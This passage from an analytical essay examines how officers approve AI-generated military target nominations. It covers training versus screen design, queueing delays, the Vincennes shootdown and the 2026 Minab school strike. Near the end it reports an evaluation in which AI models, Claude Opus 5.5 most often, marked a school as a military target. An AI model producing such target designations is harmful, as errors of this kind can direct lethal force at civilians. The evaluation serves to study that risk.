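Better evidence that training can change judgment comes from outside the military. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people a single session on biases that matter in intelligence analysis, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is already right. Some played a computer game with practice and personal feedback, and others watched an instructional video. Both reduced bias immediately, and much of the improvement lasted at least two months. The games generally worked better. People also improved on kinds of problems the session had not covered.

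*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether debiasing training carries over to a setting where nothing reminds people of it. Graduate students in professional programmes took the training either before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The course timetable determined who trained first, and the students did not know that the case was a test of bias. Students trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the favoured hypothesis.

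This makes it hard to argue that teaching can't reduce such biases, and it fits the finding that the effects of lessons in drawing trees of cases can last for months. Confirmation bias is relevant to approvers because an officer who sees the label "launcher" may look for features that a launcher has without asking whether a crane has them too.

However, the business case was still coursework, so a wrong decision harmed no one, and students had time to think and write up their reasons. Neither study trained people to judge advice from software, or tested them after a year in a job that worked against the training. The two papers also share authors, so an independent team should repeat the work with officers and target nominations.

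Skills can also fade because an aid leaves people little to do. Dobos and colleagues describe the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. Their experiment does not test this, but the worry is a reason to have officers practise regularly without the aid, particularly if they would otherwise get only one course.

### What governments have promised

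The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, contains the clearest commitment to train approvers. Under the provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

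The declaration's training provision covers targeting aids as well as weapons, and it describes something close to a long-term boost. But the declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, and the provision sets no standard for sufficient understanding, so a state could meet it with an hour of slides or a year of exercises. The provision also mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so an army could claim success merely because its officers approved fewer recommendations.

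US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has a narrower scope. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and asks for training on how a weapon's autonomy works. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it can cover software that picks out possible targets for the operator of such a weapon. A separate program that displays target nominations at headquarters is not a weapon system, so it appears to fall outside the directive, even if every strike starts with one of its nominations.

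Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version of the directive as US policy in May 2026. Under a provisional text from May 2025 in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states would take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. That text also covers weapons, not decision aids. The promise most relevant to a trained approver at headquarters is therefore unenforceable.

### Who gets the blame

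Training an officer to catch the aid's mistakes can make those mistakes look like the officer's fault. Suppose a vendor knows that its software often mistakes cranes for launchers in mountain valleys but leaves this out of the training course. An officer certified by the course then approves a strike on a crane. The army can say that it trained the officer, and the vendor can say that a human made the decision.

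The way researchers describe the problem can encourage this. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". They draw this from a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. But that finding concerns the aid as well as its user, and Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that designs that encourage people to check outputs independently are among the most effective remedies.

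They also recognise that operators are not always to blame, and attribute the result to senior decisions when an army's procedures tell officers to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, an article on the law of war, similarly argues that duties to verify a target apply at every stage, and that precautions beyond the individual operator are possible and sometimes necessary. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that software has already shaped how the decision is framed by the time a human formally authorises force.

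People can also shift blame to machines. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", where an operator defers to a machine partly to avoid guilt if things go wrong, so an army should not rule out operator fault. After a bad strike, it would be fairer to show the same screen to several officers with the same training and the same amount of time to decide. If most of them also approve, the main fault probably lies with the design, the training or the procedure. If nearly all of them reject it, the case for holding the original officer responsible is stronger.

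The objection is a reason for training records to state what the army and the vendor failed to teach, and for designers to remain answerable for faults they knew about. Armies should still train approvers, because ignorance would not protect approvers from blame and would certainly not protect civilians.

### Why an army might prefer to nudge

An army may also have reasons not to make its approvers more competent. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict, and that after about two weeks the prepared list is running out and commanders are "demanding targets". Headquarters can respond overnight by changing the sorting rule or lowering the score a nomination needs to appear. Officers who understand the scores might ask why the threshold has moved, and some would reject the extra nominations.

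Software increases the temptation to attack every lawful target because it can find them much faster. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany worry that this will weaken restraint. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Training approvers only to recognise lawful targets would not restore that restraint, and might help the army work through its list faster.

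It is still reasonable to keep some power to nudge. A commander who learns that the aid is mislabelling ambulances cannot wait for a new training course, but moving those nominations to a separate page would protect people the same day. Central changes also reach every officer at once, while training affects officers unevenly.

The suspicion that armies withhold competence on purpose is unproven so far, and West Point's teaching counts against the strongest version of it. A more likely problem is that armies will favour training that suits them, such as courses that speed up adoption by making officers less averse to software, over courses that teach officers to question a threshold. Outsiders could check for this if armies published how their training affects approvals of both valid and invalid nominations, and logged each change to the sorting rule with the reason for it.

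Shereshevsky and Shany would not leave the matter to approvers or their commanders. One idea they explore is to presume that a strike is illegal if it relies on such software and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This would be a rule rather than a boost or a nudge, and it would limit an army that wanted more strikes however it trained its officers. Shereshevsky warns, though, that an enemy might exploit the rule by moving forces closer to civilians.

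### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to have compared a boost with a nudge in target approval. The West Point study compared populations, the Israeli one compared sources and amounts of information, and the Australian one compared labels. None randomly assigned participants to training, or tried to steer their choices by changing the order of options on the screen, the defaults or the effort each choice took.

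A suitable trial would randomly assign officers to four groups. One would take a course on how the aid fails, another would use a screen that lists doubtful nominations first, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. Everyone would judge the same mix of valid and invalid nominations, then return a few months later to judge new ones on an unfamiliar screen. The third group matters because training and layout may work better together, and an army could use both.

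A large academy could run such a trial. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in wrongful approvals from 30 percent in one group to 20 percent in the other, researchers would need about 290 independent judgments of invalid nominations per group. In practice they would need more, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each officer judged ten invalid nominations, 60 officers per group might be enough. That total of 120 is about the number who took part at West Point.

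## What boosts cost when time is short

Researchers who ran such a trial would also need to time each decision, because officers who judge better may take longer. How much longer depends on the kind of boost and on whether officers spend the extra time before the shift, while reading the screen, or at every approval.

### Three prices

Training takes time up front. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, puts a one-time course in natural frequencies at less than two hours. Spread over 1,000 nominations, two hours comes to about seven seconds each. Refresher sessions would add to that. Trained officers may also work more slowly, because they will sometimes stop to check where a watchlist came from.

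A clearer display may add no time. Reading "17 of 20" takes about as long as reading "85 percent", and showing an image's age beside it saves the officer from looking it up. The airline pilots who saw the facts about nearby airports in one table decided about as quickly as those who got a recommendation.

Reflection steps, such as a written reason or a compulsory first judgment, add time to every decision, including the easy ones. Five extra minutes on each of 200 nominations add up to almost 17 hours of an officer's time. The other nominations wait in the meantime, and that delay can do far more harm than the loss of five minutes.

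### One approver and a queue

Suppose nominations reach a single approver at random moments, six an hour on average, and the approver takes them in order of arrival. Let s be the average review time in minutes and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the share of the time that the approver is busy. One nomination arrives every ten minutes on average, so ρ = s/10. If review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long, the average time from arrival to decision is

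W = s / (1 − ρ).

With a 4-minute review, W is 4/0.6, or about 7 minutes. With a 9-minute review, it is 9/0.1, or 90 minutes.

| Average review | Share of time one approver is busy | Arrival to decision, one approver | Arrival to decision, two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 40% | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 60% | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
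| 9 minutes | 90% | 90 minutes | 11 minutes |

The delay grows so fast because nominations arrive in clusters. An approver who is busy for 24 minutes of each hour can soon clear a cluster, while one who is busy for 54 minutes is still working through it when the next arrives. At ten minutes or more per review, a single approver's backlog keeps growing.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly nine minutes, the average time to a decision would be about 50 minutes instead of 90. The 90 minutes is also a long-run average, and an approver who starts with an empty queue would take many hours to fall that far behind. But the pattern holds for any queue with irregular arrivals.

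Evidence also goes out of date during the wait. An image that was two minutes old when the nomination arrived is more than an hour and a half old when the approver decides, and by then the truck it shows may have left or a family may have come home. A reflection step can therefore make the approver's judgments more careful but leave them based on an outdated image.

A second approver who shares the queue cuts the delay from 90 minutes to 11. If headquarters instead halves the number of nominations, the delay with one approver falls to about 16 minutes. The army could also require the extra five minutes for only one nomination in five, chosen for its risk, and keep the 4-minute review for the rest, for an average delay of about 11 minutes. A display that shortens a 9-minute review by one minute cuts the delay from 90 minutes to 40, so a short-term boost can be most useful when the approver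 is busiest.

Without one of these remedies, the approver will probably speed up. At 20 seconds per nomination, one person can clear 180 an hour, so no queue forms.

### Information or a recommendation

A recommendation is the obvious way to save time, and human-factors researchers have long compared it with information that leaves the choice to the user. In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air-defence task. Some saw information about each aircraft's identity, some saw a recommendation, and others saw both. All three versions helped about equally when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had seen only the information.

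*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment on displays that help pilots respond to ice on their aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing what to do about it. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger for those shown what to do.

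*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used the task closest to a targeting aid's. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should fire on which enemy. One type of support gave them the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. Reliable support of any type made decisions faster. In the condition where the aid was usually right, its errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended a choice than when it only supplied information. When the aid was less reliable, its errors reduced accuracy with both types of support.

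These experiments are small, but *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) found a similar pattern across 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance but made failures more damaging, particularly when the automation selected an action rather than only analysing information.

Whether a recommendation is worth the risk then depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose hurried officers decide correctly at these invented rates:

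| What the screen gives | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 90% | 60% |
| Recommendation | 95% | 30% |

The recommendation raises the share of correct decisions by 5 points when the aid is right and lowers it by 30 when the aid is wrong. It therefore produces more correct decisions overall if the aid is right more than six times in seven. If the extra mistakes are five times as harmful as the ones it prevents, because they are mostly strikes on the wrong people, the aid has to be right more than 30 times in 31. An army cannot tell from a vendor's overall accuracy figure whether the aid is reliable enough, because it may be much less reliable in a new area.

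Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure*, found that people relied more on a diagnostic aid when they had to hurry. This is sensible if the aid does better than a hurried person, but it becomes dangerous when the aid fails on cases that a person with more time would have caught.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) measured how different forms of AI help affected people's speed and accuracy on logic puzzles, with and without time pressure. The pressure changed which forms were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. A screen that an army has tested only on unhurried officers may therefore work differently in a crisis, and one layout may not suit every officer. However, mistakes on the puzzles harmed no one, and the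 participants were not trained for the task. The study of West Point cadets, who had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, is a better guide to hurried military judgment, but every cadet got the same kind of advice.

An air-defence crew that has watched an aircraft for three minutes could still benefit from a recommendation at the end, as the diverting pilots did once they knew the evidence.

### The Vincennes and the research that followed

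On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

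Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, but that description fits badly, because the Aegis combat system held the correct data but did not recommend that the crew hold fire. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether the aircraft was climbing. To find out, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display during a gun battle.

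A line showing the aircraft's recent altitude would have been a short-term boost that took none of the captain's time. Officers would not have had to remember one altitude while reading the next. It might still not have been enough, since the investigators also thought stress and expectation had distorted how the crew interpreted the data.

The shootdown led the Navy to fund a research programme in the 1990s called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. One of its products was a prototype display for officers in a ship's combat centre. It plotted each contact's history and showed the evidence for and against its being a threat. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested it with eight expert Navy teams, who used their existing system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, teams identified more of the critical contacts early, spent less time asking each other to clarify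 the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

The first two results suggest that the display improved officers' understanding without slowing them down. The third is harder to interpret, because officers would also take more defensive actions if they had only become readier to act. Eight teams are too few to show how often such a display would prevent a rare disaster.

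TADMUS researchers Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and their colleagues also trained officers to build a story that explained a contact's behaviour, look for evidence that did not fit, and consider other explanations. Before doing this, officers were taught to check quickly whether there was time to wait, whether a mistake would have serious consequences, and whether the situation was unfamiliar. If any answer was no, they were to act on their first assessment.

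This design takes less time than a compulsory reflection step, because the officer learns when there is time to reflect as well as how to do it. But a frightened officer can misjudge how much time is left. The captain of the Vincennes believed that an attacker was closing on his ship, so by his own estimate he would have had little time for the test.

Trusting the machine more would not have solved the problem. In 2003, according to Talbert, Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The Vincennes crew had misread accurate data and the Patriot crews accepted incorrect classifications, but all of them thought they had to decide immediately.

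### Urgency from the target, tempo from headquarters

When an aircraft is closing on a ship, nobody on the ship can postpone the deadline for a decision. A building on a target list imposes no such deadline, so if the approver of a strike on it has only a minute, that is because the institution wants a certain number of strikes by a certain hour. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what the army would lose if the approver took another hour.

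Delay can matter even when the target is a building. An opening attack works partly by surprise, and commanders who spread it over a week give the enemy time to move missiles and people. This is a reason to carry out the strikes together, but officers can still check most fixed targets in the weeks before.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that targeting software can itself create the shortage of time, because it lists so many targets so quickly that people skip steps meant to verify them. Commanders may then anchor on an early estimate of civilian casualties and adjust it too little when new information arrives, and those who repeatedly follow the software may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. Dorsey recommends training throughout a system's life to counter this, but training cannot restore the time officers lose to longer lists. She relies on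 legal analysis, research on bias and reported cases, so she identifies a risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

Faster software does not have to reduce the time people have for judgment. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the 72-hour cycle the US military uses to plan its daily air sorties and suggest that AI could shorten it while maintaining human judgment. If software did a day of that work in an hour, headquarters could start the sorties 23 hours sooner, or give some of that time to the people who check the targets. Talbert argues that armies will usually choose speed, because they measure momentum and seldom reward deliberation.

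### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials.

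The physical evidence is the best-established part of the record. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to officials cited in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The main database continued to list the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old.

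The officials also blamed tempo, telling Bloomberg that an order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets and that Maven had helped reduce hours of work on target lists to minutes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. The assault hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and prepared much of the list beforehand.

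The role of AI is less certain. Officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a further claim from Bloomberg that Maven recommended the site. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. The headline's statement that a human made the final call is the belief of David Petraeus, a retired general, not a finding.

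In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected the early speculation about AI, citing its own sources. In April, Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) placed the strike in a series that included the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians there. Armies clearly can make such mistakes without AI, but human error does not rule out a role for software. If staff believed that Maven checked for stale intelligence, and it did not, they were mistaken about what the software could do.

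A boost could correct that kind of mistake quickly. Staff needed to know one fact, that the system did not reliably detect changes in a site's use. A display with "latest image: seven years old" beside the nomination would have taken a second or two to read. That knowledge and the display would not have retrieved the analyst's note from the other system, but they would have given an officer a reason to ask for a newer picture, and newer pictures showed a school.

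The check would not have taken long, either. If looking at a recent image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 fixed targets takes about 167 hours of work, or roughly one long shift for 20 people. Even if a proper check took an hour per target, 100 people could finish in ten hours. The United States chose when the war would begin, so the shortage of time at Minab came from the institution's own schedule rather than from anything about the school.

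After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to disqualify a target. An anonymous source cited by Bloomberg said the functions have already found some anomalies. They may well prevent mistakes, but they also give staff more reason to expect the software to catch stale intelligence, so staff could find it harder to notice what it misses.

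A later test by the evaluation company Vals shows why a fresh image and a model to read it may not be enough. Researchers asked AI models to mark military targets on satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the compound. When told that the images were real, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The simulation does not show that any of these models had a part in the strike. It also does not show that Palantir's new functions would fail, because finding targets is a different task from finding reasons against one. It does suggest that a person should check the images for features such as the wall.

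Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding about the attack does not settle how much the software contributed.

### Hertwig's six rules

Hertwig's 2017 paper offers six rules for choosing between boosting and nudging. Rules 2 to 5, on unclear goals, hidden nudges, untrustworthy designers and lasting change, became the later checklist, under which nudging is questionable on almost any targeting screen. The other two rules matter when time is short. Rule 1 is to nudge if people lack the ability or motivation to learn, and Hertwig treats it as a requirement that no other advantage can offset. Rule 6 is to consider the alternative if either approach risks serious unintended effects, which he would weigh with the other advantages and disadvantages. An officer may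 have every ability the course requires and still be unable to use it after fourteen hours on shift, with nine nominations waiting. Hertwig writes about people whose mental resources are "severely compromised", and a badly run headquarters can put good officers in that state.

The first rule fits a crew under missile attack much better than a staff working through a list of buildings. Applied strictly, it would favour nudges wherever time is short, but it treats the condition people are in as fixed, and an army controls much of that condition. If officers can't think because headquarters has sent them too many nominations, the army can send fewer.

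Hertwig also weighs the effort of deciding against the harm from errors. A default saves that effort but causes errors when it doesn't suit the case. His main concern is the welfare of the people who choose, and in discussing organ donation he explicitly sets aside the effects on others. In targeting, those effects matter most. The minutes an approver saves are a small benefit compared with the life of someone in the building, so counting only the effects on the approver would favour speed far too often.

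The sixth rule also applies to boosts. Officers certified in statistical reasoning may feel entitled to decide faster, and their commanders may send them more nominations because they are trained. An army would discover this only by tracking review times and wrongful approvals after the course.

A footnote in the paper adds a reason for suspicion. In a theoretical model by Hertwig and Ryall, a policy-maker may avoid teaching people to overcome a bias because the bias will be useful for steering them later. Hertwig does not know how far this applies to real policy-makers. An army that did this would leave its officers inclined to accept whatever is at the top of the list, in case headquarters needs them to.

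### What should happen when nobody decides in time

These considerations point to a combined design, with boosts where there is time and a protective default (no attack unless the approver acts) where there is not. The right version depends on who sets the deadline:

| Situation | Who sets the deadline | Support for the approver | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A building on a planned list | Headquarters | Training, clear evidence, a written reason, a recent image | No strike |
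| A truck that may drive away | Partly the target | Training, clear evidence, a short set of checks | No strike, and keep watching |
| An object closing on friendly forces | The target | Training, clear evidence, perhaps a recommendation | Depends on what the object may be |

For buildings, the default has to do more than require someone to press a button, because a rule of that kind did not prevent the reported 20-second approvals. A stronger default would also cancel a nomination when its evidence gets too old and block approval of any site that nobody has compared with a recent image. Talbert proposes a similar check for the written reason, pausing authorisation if the decision-maker cannot say plainly why the target qualifies. He admits that people under pressure will find ways around such steps or treat them as a formality.

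Holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not shoot at it. The captain of the Vincennes knew about the Stark when he had to decide whether to fire on Flight 655 fourteen months later.

The two cases give a rough idea of how certain a crew should be before firing. Let p be the chance that an approaching aircraft is an attacker. If holding fire on an attacker costs 37 lives and firing on an airliner costs 290, firing saves lives on average only if

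p × 37 > (1 − p) × 290,

which means that p must be above about 89 percent. The sum ignores a great deal, including the chance that a missile sinks the ship and the argument that sailors accept risks that passengers do not. But it suggests that where an aircraft may be full of civilians, a crew that runs out of time should usually hold.

Against a small drone, by contrast, the better preset is to engage unless someone objects, within limits that a commander has approved in advance. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes how an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Nobody detected it, so no default would have saved them. But if a crew had seen it coming, mistakenly firing at some other uncrewed aircraft would have done little harm, apart from the danger of falling debris, while holding fire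 could have led to six deaths. This preset would be dangerous in airspace where the radar cannot reliably tell a drone from a piloted light aircraft.

The truck is the hardest case. If it carries a launcher and the approver holds, the crew may fire on friendly troops an hour later. The army can reduce this risk without approving strikes by default. It can warn the troops, keep a sensor on the truck and move urgent nominations to the front of the queue. In the earlier example with 9-minute reviews, suppose one nomination in six is urgent and the approver takes it as soon as the current review ends. Urgent nominations then get a decision in about 19 minutes on average instead of 90, while the others wait about 104. Nineteen minutes is still too long for soldiers under fire, so they would need their own approver.

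Commanders can also abuse a fast lane by labelling a building urgent simply because they want it struck today. The army could require anyone who uses the label to state when the opportunity will disappear and why, and check afterwards how often that was true. It should also record what happened after each hold, including when a launcher went on to fire. Otherwise, officers may learn that letting time run out is the safest choice for them, even if the troops waiting for an answer are harmed.
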